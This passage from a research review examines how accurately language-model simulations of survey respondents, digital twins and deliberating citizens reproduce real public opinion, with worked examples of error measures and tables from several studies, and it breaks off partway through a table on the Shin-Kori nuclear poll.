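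Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how each attribute, such as age or income, relates to each rating with the other attributes held constant. Of these estimates, 48 per cent differed significantly from the human ones. In about a third of those cases the sign was reversed, so a trait associated with warmer feelings in people was associated with colder feelings in the simulation.

When the researchers left party and ideology out of the description, the model's ratings of political groups became much less accurate, while leaving out everything else barely changed the error. The model evidently got most of its accuracy from the political labels. The researchers also ran one prompt in April, June and July of 2023. OpenAI updated the model in late June, and in the July run the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. The model was simulating opinions from 2016 and 2020, so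 this shift can't reflect a change in public opinion.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) describe how simulated answers can flatten and misportray identity groups. Misportraying a group means attributing views to its members that they don't hold.

### Tests on newer models

The problems have persisted since ChatGPT 3.5 became obsolete. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison of digital twins with high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues (2026) answer the title question of *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* with "Not really". Synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic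 groups and to present some answers as nearly universal.

Pew's simulated respondents were digital twins, so a detailed description of each person does not fix these faults. The match can be weak for single individuals too. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave answers that correlate at only about 0.2 with those of the people they copy. Models' poor representation of Republicans also bears directly on the experiment in which AI-written compromises on abortion failed badly among simulated conservative voters.

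Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compares the answers of three leading models with the results of ten surveys of Americans and Canadians, on subjects including health, crime, education and values. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Using the survey's average answer for everyone would have been more accurate than the models' answers.

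A model can correctly predict which way a group leans and still fail this test. Suppose 65 per cent of graduates and 55 per cent of non-graduates support a policy, and the two groups are equal in size. An estimate of 60 per cent, the overall average, is off by 5 points for each group. A model that estimates 72 per cent for graduates and 48 per cent for non-graduates gets the direction right but is off by 7 points for each. In general, a model that more than doubles a group's distance from the average has a larger error than one that ignores the distance.

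In Ratto's data, however, the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, group differences disappeared. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models sometimes distorted the same group's answers to the same question in different ways. A researcher therefore can't correct a simulated electorate by shrinking every group difference by a fixed factor.

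The polling company Verasight has run several similar tests. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing, but its results fit with Ratto's. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, used a survey of 1,500 adults and found average errors between 4 and 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The average error within demographic groups was 8 points. Verasight's follow-up, *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, found that neither using the newer GPT-5 nor adding information about each persona reliably improved the results.

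Verasight then built the strongest system it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the error was 6.8 points with 500 simulated respondents and 6.7 with 5,000. Using ten times as many respondents reduced the error by only 0.1 points, as one would expect if nearly all the error is common to the whole panel. A poll of n randomly chosen people on an evenly split question has an average error of about 40/√n percentage points, so an error of 6.8 points corresponds to a poll of about 35 people.

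Elections should suit simulation better, since journalists and pollsters write so much about them. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares the predicted margin between the two main parties with the result in 14 races. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Because of that weighting, and because an error in the margin is about twice the error in each party's share, these figures aren't comparable with the 6.8 points above. The simulation was worse than the polls, though not hopeless, and 14 races are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

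### Party stereotypes, rare groups and the order of facts

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, examine how models arrive at their answers. They gave 18 models the profiles of respondents to a large American survey from 2021 and had the models predict the respondents' answers to 30 policy questions. They chose 2021 because it was the latest year reasonably sure to fall within every model's training data, which if anything gives the models an advantage.

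They point out that the usual measure of success, the percentage of answers predicted correctly, is misleading when most people agree. If 900 of 1,000 people support a policy, anyone can score 90 per cent by predicting support every time. They therefore also use the "proportionate reduction in error",

(E₁ − E₂) / E₁,

where E₁ is the number of errors from always predicting the majority answer and E₂ is the number the model makes. On the policy with 900 supporters, a model that is right 88 per cent of the time makes 120 errors where the simple rule makes 100, and scores −0.2. If opinion had divided 550 to 450, a model that was right only 70 per cent of the time would have scored 0.33, because it would have cut the errors from 450 to 300.

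The models did better than random guessing, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones, but Shor and colleagues judge the errors too large for practical use. They also did not see enough improvement over time to suggest that the problem will soon disappear. On every issue, the models relied heavily on the respondent's party, and there was much less evidence that they made sensible use of anything else in the profile.

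Simulations that rely on party predict the answers of typical partisans well and those of everybody else badly. Shor and colleagues find that accuracy falls substantially for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans, although some advocates of simulation expect it to be most useful for groups that pollsters have trouble reaching. This seriously limits tests of value-aggregation procedures, because people with unusual combinations of views are often the ones who can accept a compromise between the main camps, and a simulation that assigns them to a camp removes them from the test population.

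Reordering the facts in a profile, without rewording them, could also move the estimate of national opinion by ten points or more. People's opinions don't depend on whether their age is listed before their income, so any such change is error. It could easily reverse a simulated referendum that real voters would decide by 52 to 48. Shuffling the facts separately for each persona averages the effect over many orders, but the average may still be wrong. Repeating the whole trial with several fixed orders is more informative, because it shows whether the same procedure wins each time.

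Shor and colleagues describe earlier work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers randomised the order of the answers to remove this bias, the models' choices became close to uniformly random, so their apparent opinions had largely reflected the answer labels.

### Why simulated answers are too uniform

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may operate in the same simulation.

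The training that turns a base model into an assistant pushes it towards answers that people approve of. Real survey respondents give plenty of answers that nobody would approve of in an assistant, so if the training carries over to role-play, extreme and unfriendly opinions will be too rare. The shift in ChatGPT's ratings between April and July 2023 fits this pattern. Bisbee and colleagues suggest such training as one explanation, but they also note that new training text could have caused the shift. Lyman and colleagues (2025) compare aligned and unaligned models, which gives more direct evidence than the ChatGPT update because OpenAI has not disclosed what the update changed.

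This cause can't explain everything. It accounts for missing coldness towards religious minorities, but simulated Democrats were colder towards conservatives than real ones are.

Another cause is the detail that models write into personas, which Li and colleagues found shifts the opinions the personas express. Suppose a census record describes a 50-year-old electrician in Ohio, and men like him are divided on a new environmental law. If a model adds that he enjoys hiking and worries about the rivers near his home, the persona will lean toward supporting the law. One such persona makes little difference, but if the model often adds environmental concerns, the simulated electorate will support the law more than the real one does. Model-written detail may have contributed to the surplus of progressives in the PERSONA dataset, since GPT-4 completed its open-ended fields.

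The internet text used to train models seldom states its author's demographic background, as Shor and colleagues observe. An 80-year-old widow who writes about gardening rarely mentions her age or that she is widowed. Text that does connect a group with an opinion is more likely to be about the group, and outsiders often write it. A model trained on such text will reflect a group's reputation better than the range of its members' views.

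The last cause is the way the model selects its answers. Suppose 60 per cent of a group support a policy, and a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to "yes" for each persona from that group. If it samples its answers, about 60 per cent of the personas will say yes. If it always gives the most likely answer, all of them will. The model's temperature, T, covers the range between these extremes. The chance of each answer is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability the model assigns to it. At T = 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and as T approaches zero the chance that it gives the most likely answer approaches 1.

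### Too little variety and too much difference

Simulated people differ too little from one another, while the groups they belong to differ too much. The same arithmetic can produce both effects. In this example, two parties of equal size lean in opposite directions on one policy and both lean towards yes on another, with a 20-point gap between them on each. The table shows the percentage who say yes when a perfectly informed model answers at different temperatures.

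| How the model answers | Divisive policy: party A / party B / everyone | Popular policy: party A / party B / everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling (T = 1) | 60 / 40 / 50 | 80 / 60 / 70 |
| T = 0.5 | 69 / 31 / 50 | 94 / 69 / 82 |
| T = 0.2 | 88 / 12 / 50 | 99.9 / 88 / 94 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Answers within each party become less varied from row to row on both policies. On the divisive policy, the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100. On the popular policy, the gap grows slightly and then disappears, and an answer that 70 per cent of people would give becomes universal. The table therefore reproduces the exaggerated partisans in Bisbee and colleagues' study, Pew's nearly universal answers, and Ratto's finding that models overstate group differences on some topics and understate them on others.

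It also shows how a simulation can get the national average exactly right while misrepresenting both parties, as it does on the divisive policy in every row below the first. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of notes on this literature, cites an extreme case from Sun and colleagues (2024), where 99.96 per cent of simulated Democrats and 99.22 per cent of simulated Republicans voted for their party's candidate. If the parties are about equal in size, this electorate still produces a plausible election result.

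Real models don't start with perfect knowledge, and raising the temperature did not fix the simulated votes in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A model that has learned to give one best answer may assign it a probability of nearly 1, so even faithful sampling returns it almost every time. Asking a model what a conservative nurse would say can lead to the same error, because the natural reply is what the typical conservative nurse would say.

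The overall spread of the answers doesn't always reveal the problem either. The variance of a whole population is the average variance within its groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. Suppose two equal parties give a politician average ratings of 70 and 30, with a standard deviation of 25 within each party. The standard deviation for the whole population is √(25² + 20²), or about 32. If a simulation puts the averages at 80 and 20, with a standard deviation of only 10 within each party, the total is √(10² + 30²), which is also about 32, even though the gap between the parties has grown from 40 points to 60 and members of each party disagree much less. When the parties agree on a rating, no gap between them offsets the lost variation within each party, so the total spread falls sharply. That would explain why Bisbee and colleagues found the spread smallest for feelings about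 racial and religious groups.

The effect on a veto test depends on the topic. On the divisive policy, the simulation turns each party into a solid bloc, giving it vetoes that the real, divided party would not have. On the popular policy, the simulation leaves out the 30 per cent who say no, along with any veto they were entitled to. Trials on partisan topics will therefore make a rule that protects minorities look more necessary than it is, while trials on topics with broad agreement will make it look unnecessary. Testing both kinds of topic at least shows whether the result depends on which is used.

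Simulations can also understate the differences between parties. In Verasight's strongest system, the answers within each party were pulled towards an even split, which made the parties too much alike. It is therefore worth checking the system in use before assuming that it exaggerates partisan differences.

### Questions that simulated people answer well

Simulated answers are most accurate on questions that pollsters ask constantly and that divide people by party. In Verasight's first tests, the error on Donald Trump's approval rating was around 4 points, well below the error on less common questions. Its strongest system again did well on Trump's approval but was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer questions. Verasight repeated the comparison in January 2026 with GPT-5.2 and 2,000 adults, and its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* again finds political questions the most suitable. Models do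 better on such questions because their training data contains a great deal about the answers and because their errors about the two parties tend to cancel.

Models also tend to reproduce rankings more accurately than amounts. ChatGPT ranked social groups by popularity much as people do, even though its ratings were too uniform. Researchers can probably use a simulation to learn roughly which of ten familiar policies are popular, but they cannot use it to tell whether 45 or 55 per cent of people support a policy.

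Human surveys are an imperfect standard. The Pew Research Center says that "opt-in" polls, whose participants sign themselves up, have given false results for young adults and for rare behaviour and beliefs, and that even polls with random samples have gone badly wrong when researchers weighted them poorly. According to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), opt-in panels are also increasingly vulnerable to fraud in which AI completes surveys for the reward. If some of the "human" answers in such a panel came from a language model, a close match with simulated answers is partly a match between two models. Comparisons with surveys that recruit people at random, as Pew's do, are therefore more useful.

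Value-aggregation procedures mostly raise questions that simulations don't answer well. Simulations do better on questions like presidential approval, which pollsters ask in the same wording every month and which has thousands of published results. When a procedure drafts a new statement on abortion or the duties of an AI system, no polls of that statement exist, and the reactions that matter most are those of people who might find it unacceptable. For such a statement, 12.8 points is a better estimate of a simulation's possible error than 4 points.

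## Simulated copies of particular individuals

A vote among digital twins can give the right result even if every twin is a bad copy of the person it simulates. If the twins in a simulated town cast exactly the residents' ballots but with the names mixed up, so that each twin votes the way some other resident would, a rule that ignores names still picks the same winner, and the proportional veto core doesn't change either. More ordinary errors also leave a vote count unchanged if they cancel out.

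The mix-up matters more in other procedures. If each resident has an AI representative, the mix-up leaves people with representatives who argue for somebody else's opinions. A procedure that extrapolates each person's values also depends on the reasons behind their opinions. Suppose Ann and Ben both oppose assisted dying, Ann because she thinks doctors would put pressure on disabled patients, and Ben because his religion forbids it. Good evidence that no such pressure occurs would change Ann's mind but not Ben's. If Ann's twin had Ben's reason, it would still vote correctly for her today, but the procedure would get her extrapolated volition wrong.

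Pew judged its digital twins on population totals, which would not reveal mistakes like these. Two other research groups compared each twin with the person it copies, and at first their conclusions seemed opposite.

### How an 85 per cent score is calculated

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the more optimistic study. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using the script of the American Voices Project and adding its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers built each twin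 from that participant's interview transcript.

The study became famous for one number, 85 per cent, which is easy to misread as the share of answers the twins got right. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief by the researchers, explains that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is called normalized accuracy:

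(share of answers on which the twin matches the person) / (share on which the person matches their own later answers).

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions, and two weeks later she gives the same answer to 80 of them. Her simulated twin matches her first answers on 68. The twin's normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent, although it was wrong on 32 questions. If a man repeats only 60 of his answers, a twin that matches 51 of his first answers also scores 85 per cent.

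The division makes sense because nobody can expect a twin to predict answers that the person would not repeat. But an imperfect twin can score 100 per cent or more. If a man answers each question at random, saying yes 90 per cent of the time, his two sets of answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always answers yes will match him 90 per cent of the time and score about 110 per cent (90/82).

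Park and colleagues have since rerun the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and now report the raw figures. Dividing them by the participants' own consistency of 79.5 per cent gives the normalized scores:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap closed between the commonest answer and the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
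| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody scores 75 per cent, so 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The last column better measures how closely a twin matches its particular human. By this measure, an interview helps a great deal and demographics help almost not at all. A short self-description written by the participant did no better than demographics (59.7 per cent of answers matched). This counts against invented personas, whose records usually contain little more than demographics and a few lines of description.

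Even part of the two-hour interview provides a benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, the twins still matched 67.1 per cent of the answers.

### Twins built from 500 answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues are much less optimistic in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025; later version published in 2026 as *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors*). They built each twin from one person's answers to 500 questions, which took the person almost two and a half hours to complete. Of these, 279 were about personality and 85 tested cognitive abilities. The rest covered demographics, economic preferences, purchases and well-known experiments on irrational choices. They gave GPT-4.1 the full record, about 128,000 characters, as part of the prompt.

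The researchers then ran 19 studies on the same people and their twins, with 164 outcomes registered in advance, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The studies involved 1,784 people, according to the Scimex news release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so the model could not have learned their results in training.

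Peng and colleagues measure accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, where the range is six points, an average miss of 1.5 points gives an accuracy of 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. The twins averaged 0.748, only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers score. People scored 0.817 against their own earlier answers, though on a different set of tasks.

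The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only 0.197. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins contained some information about individuals, but not much.

Twins that had the 500 answers were barely more accurate than twins that had only 14 demographic facts, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The 500 answers also did not improve estimates of the population's average answer, but they did raise the correlation and bring the spread of answers closer to the real one.

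### Why agreement and correlation can differ

High agreement and low correlation can be true of the same twins, especially when most people give the same answer. In this example, 90 of 100 people support a policy and so do 90 of their twins:

| | Twin says yes | Twin says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Person says no | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The twins give the same answer as their human counterparts in 86 cases out of 100, but the correlation between their answers is only 0.22. Assigning the 90 yeses and 10 noes to the twins at random would produce 82 matches on average, so modelling each individual adds only four. With the same correlation on a policy that divides people evenly, the twins would match their counterparts in just 61 cases out of 100.

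A count of the twins' votes on this policy would be exactly right. But if the twins served as representatives, seven of the ten opponents would be represented by a twin that supported the policy, and people with unusual opinions need a representative most.

Correlation can also improve with little or no gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both say 3, while twins built from the full record might say 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair shows correctly who feels less in control. In one of the real studies, on this same feeling, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

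Correlation does not detect an error that affects everyone equally. In a vote by ratings, if the twins all rate one option a point too high and the others correctly, the wrong option may win even if the correlation for every option is perfect.

Peng and colleagues correlate answers across people for each question, whereas the original interview study correlated them across questions for each person, which usually gives a higher figure. If nearly everyone rates honesty as very important and fashion as unimportant, a twin given no information about its human can still reproduce that pattern, and its answers will correlate highly with almost anybody's. Correlating across people is therefore the better test of whether a twin is a copy of one person rather than of people in general.

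The language model's correlation may be only about 0.2 because the 500 answers don't reveal much about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar study, rather than because the model wasted most of the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records, along with other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people in the training data.

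### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which their twins distort the people they copy. The first is that the twins are not individual enough. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from those of their own humans, but only 0.175 away from those GPT-4.1 gave when it had no information about any person.

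The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were even closer, at 0.132, to the answers of twins given only the person's demographics. Most of the person's 500 answers apparently had little influence once the model had their age, party, income and other demographics.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. A system of AI representatives with this fault would serve some citizens better than others, even if every citizen had answered the same 500 questions.

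The twins' answers also differed from their humans' in consistent directions. They expressed more belief that people are fair and can be trusted, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more comfort with hiring by algorithm and targeted advertising. Because such errors all point the same way, they don't cancel in a vote count. A simulated public that is too trusting of technology would be a particularly poor judge of rules for AI systems.

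Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to score perfectly, regardless of how much the people they copied knew. They also failed to reproduce some common biases. For example, people tend to stay with whatever option is preselected. The twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one. An experimenter who validates twins only on classic studies could therefore be badly misled.

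Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best result was a correlation of 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. The twins did worse on political outcomes than on social or personality ones, which is a problem for using them to simulate votes.

### The interview researchers' reply

In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised their paper to test these criticisms on their own twins. Using Claude Opus 5.5, they compared twins built from demographics with twins built from both the interview and the survey answers:

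| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Richer data roughly halved these errors. But the correlations between questions were still nearly twice as strong as in real people, so even these twins would exaggerate how often the same people lose on every issue.

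The best evidence against the criticism that simulated copies fail to capture individual differences comes from a test with 200 participants. Twins built from demographics alone matched the person on 61 per cent of questions but matched a simulation with no personal information on 75 per cent, as Peng and colleagues would expect. Twins built from the interview and survey matched the person on 73 per cent and the generic simulation on 64 per cent. They also agreed slightly more often with the person than with the demographic stereotype. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 points, although the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

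Nothing reduced the twins' excess rationality. In the economic games, where participants chose how much real money to share or risk, what people said about their lives and values did not help the model predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins with the richest data, 0.27 for demographic twins, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

Park and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' personal data and answers. It matched 75.2 per cent of a new person's survey answers, compared with 69.0 per cent for the same model without the training. Training on demographics alone gave only 62.2 per cent, so the improvement depended on the personal data. In the economic games the trained model was closer on average, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer, which makes it useless for telling people apart. The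 method also needs hundreds of real people to answer the target questions first, and a researcher testing reactions to a newly drafted statement doesn't have those answers. Peng and colleagues tried basing their twins on Centaur, a model trained more generally to predict human behaviour, but it did worse than GPT-4.1.

Part of the disagreement between the two groups comes from the questions they asked. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview's, but by their own count the interviews still state the answer to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. Peng and colleagues gave participants novel tasks, to which their earlier answers were less relevant. The newer model probably helped too. Five of the researchers on the interview study founded or hold shares in companies that simulate people, though they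 designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

### What both groups find

Both groups find that demographics alone produce poor copies of individuals, and that detailed personal data makes twins better at reflecting how one person differs from another. They also agree that twins remain too alike and too rational. Neither group thinks twins can simply replace the people they copy.

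Even the best twins would be unreliable representatives. At the best untrained score, 72.8 per cent, a twin answering 100 survey questions for someone would get about 27 wrong. The person would change their own earlier answers on about 20, but could explain a change or take it back. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, also notes that the interview study measured only answers to questionnaires and tasks, not whether a twin could pass for the person in conversation or keep doing so over time.

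Extrapolation is even harder for a twin, because it concerns situations the person has not yet faced. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers at MIT and elsewhere tested this. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing, then had language models predict each person's present beliefs and answers in new hypothetical situations. The best model got 77.6 per cent of the present beliefs right but only 68.6 per cent of the new answers. The participants' own consistency over two weeks was 85.7 per cent. Longer interviews did not reliably improve predictions for the new situations, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.8 to 59.0 per cent as the interview went on.

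The models had most trouble predicting whether a person would change their mind. On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted that someone's view would shift, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time. But it was right about whether a view would shift only 49 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss. These figures are rough because there were only 54 participants, but the weakness is serious for extrapolation, since a twin that can't predict whether new evidence would change a person's mind can't work out what that person would want if they knew more.

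## Simulated deliberation compared with real deliberation

A digital twin may answer a survey well even if it can't predict what would change a person's mind, because a survey records current opinions. A trial of deliberation depends mostly on that prediction, because citizens' assemblies and similar procedures have people study an issue and discuss it before they decide. A simulated assembly therefore has to start from realistic opinions and then change them for the same reasons that real people change theirs.

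One reason people change their minds during deliberation is what the other participants say. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links surveys to the transcripts of an event at which 617 people deliberated in 116 groups. When people voiced more support for a position in a group's discussion, the group's opinion later moved further towards it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their support well, but not when their arguments were new. This is the pattern one would expect if good arguments from other people change minds, but it doesn't prove persuasion, because a group that already leaned towards a position might both voice support for it and move towards it.

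Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether persona agents do the same. They set two conditions for a simulated deliberation meant to represent a population. The agents should reproduce the population's distribution of opinion across demographic groups, and what they hear from one another should influence their conclusions.

### Korean personas before the debate

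The agents were 640 invented Koreans, each with a demographic profile and a written life description. They answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, on the environment and the low birth rate, by choosing between two positions. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. The table shows the percentage who chose the first position.

| Choice | People | Personas | Model with no persona |
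|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68 | 90 | 100 |
| Penalties before voluntary action | 54 | 43 | 18 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70 | 97 | 1 |
| Renewables technology before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 100 |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 100 |
| Tax breaks before cash for families | 56 | 11 | 0 |
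| Easier housing loans before reserved homes | 53 | 98 | 49 |

The personas were off by 31 points on average, while guessing 50 per cent for every question would have been off by only 9.

Within demographic groups, the average gap was 29 points. In 110 comparisons, the real survey showed one group favouring a position more than another did. The personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of these, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. They did no better when the real groups differed by more than five points, matching the direction in 14 of those 39 comparisons and reversing it in 19.

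The real respondents had chosen from longer lists of options, so Jang and colleagues also gave the personas the original questionnaires. The gap stayed at about 31 points, and the personas' answers were much more alike than those of real people. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options each, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people matched in the same way.

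Other models did little better. Across six models, the average gap ranged from 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction of group differences right in more than half of the comparisons. The life descriptions didn't help, since personas with only demographic attributes were off by 30 points. Sampling at a higher temperature left the gap at 31 points, so the answers were not one-sided merely because the model always picked the most likely answer.

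### Agents who never hear one another

Jang and colleagues put six agents in each debate, three on each side of a question. Each agent read the whole discussion so far and spoke once per round, for three rounds. Each agent also chose privately between the two positions before the debate and after every round. The debates covered seven of the eight questions, because too few personas opposed flexible work to fill one side of a debate.

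The transcripts look like deliberation. Agents responded to one another's points more often as the rounds went on, and the average number of distinct reasons each agent gave rose from 2.3 to 4.1. Nearly half of the agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions an even split became a clear majority.

To test whether the agents were persuading one another, the researchers reran the same rooms as "sealed monologues". Each agent spoke as often as before on the same question, but saw only its own earlier statements. If agents change their minds because of other agents' arguments, a sealed room should stay near its even split. The table shows how many of the six GPT-6-sol agents held the first position at the end, when three had held it at the start.

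| Question | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties or voluntary action | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewables or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare or curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks or cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loans or reserved homes | 5.70 | 5.55 |

The final split between the two sides in each room was nearly the same whether or not the agents could hear one another. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half an agent per room, even allowing for sampling error. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 per cent of agents changed sides in the debates and 39 to 44 per cent did in the monologues.

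The agents seem to move largely in response to their own words. When the researchers asked the survey question again without letting the agents speak, 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split, so unstable answers do not explain the movement.

The agents had some influence on one another. The gap between a debate and a monologue by the same six agents was about a third of an agent larger than the gap between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were close to evenly divided. On the other questions, the model gave nearly every persona the same answer, so a debate could change little. One divided question is weak evidence of how much simulated people influence one another when they disagree.

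People can also talk themselves into a position, so a stricter comparison would have real participants write out their views alone too. But the result is already a problem for trials of deliberation. Suppose a researcher simulates a discussion with and without a moderator who draws out quiet members. If the agents hardly respond to one another, both versions will produce the same decisions, even if the moderator would make a large difference to people. The same fault could explain why the mix of participants had no detectable effect in Cho and Wu's simulated public meetings.

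Researchers also can't detect the problem by grading the transcripts. Two language models acting as judges scored the sealed monologues at least as high as the debates on justification, concern for the common good and respect. They also scored rooms in which nobody changed sides at least as high as rooms in which many did, on every measure except the common good. The judges' scores are themselves of doubtful reliability. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while two models made by other companies gave them 1.95, and two human annotators agreed only weakly with each other on that scale.

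### Where the agents end up

The starting opinions in a room also had surprisingly little effect on its final position. On six of the seven questions, rooms finished in similar positions whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. On five questions, real public opinion lay outside the range of these final positions.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had found a similar pull in GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a "default" agent told only that it was American. Each agent repeatedly rated how serious the problem was. The default agent's rating hardly changed, and the partisans' ratings drifted towards it, even in debates that did not include the default agent.

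In debates simulated by Taubenfeld and colleagues, pairs of Republican agents became more moderate as they talked, and so did pairs of Democratic agents. Real people can become more polarised instead. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which this happened to Labour and Conservative supporters in England who discussed government policy in like-minded groups. When Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent, all the agents' opinions shifted in a Republican direction, although their descriptions stayed the same. They concluded that simulated debaters converge on the model's own view.

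Those models are obsolete, and the Korean experiment suggests a different explanation for the pull. With no persona, GPT-6-sol always chose renewables over recycling technology. Its personas mostly chose recycling, and so did the rooms, even though half the agents in each room had started out favouring renewables. The model without a persona and the personas also gave opposite answers on climate adaptation, and the rooms again followed the personas. On both questions, the agents moved towards the answer the model gives when assigned the kind of person described, which can differ from the answer it gives without a persona. A researcher who had checked for bias by questioning the model without a persona would have predicted the wrong majority on both.

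A single line in the prompt can stop nearly all of this movement. When Jang and colleagues reminded each agent of its starting position before it first spoke, the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero. In the other five models, the share fell from between 40 and 49 per cent to between 1 and 15 per cent. Removing the agent's own statements from the transcript before the private survey brought much of the movement back. A researcher can therefore make simulated citizens easy to sway or almost immovable without changing the procedure under test. Researchers would need human data to determine which setting is right.

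### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a panel answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, and answers the survey again. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, choosing people who matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's description gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors.

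The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then either debated in groups of six or wrote sealed monologues. The table shows the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
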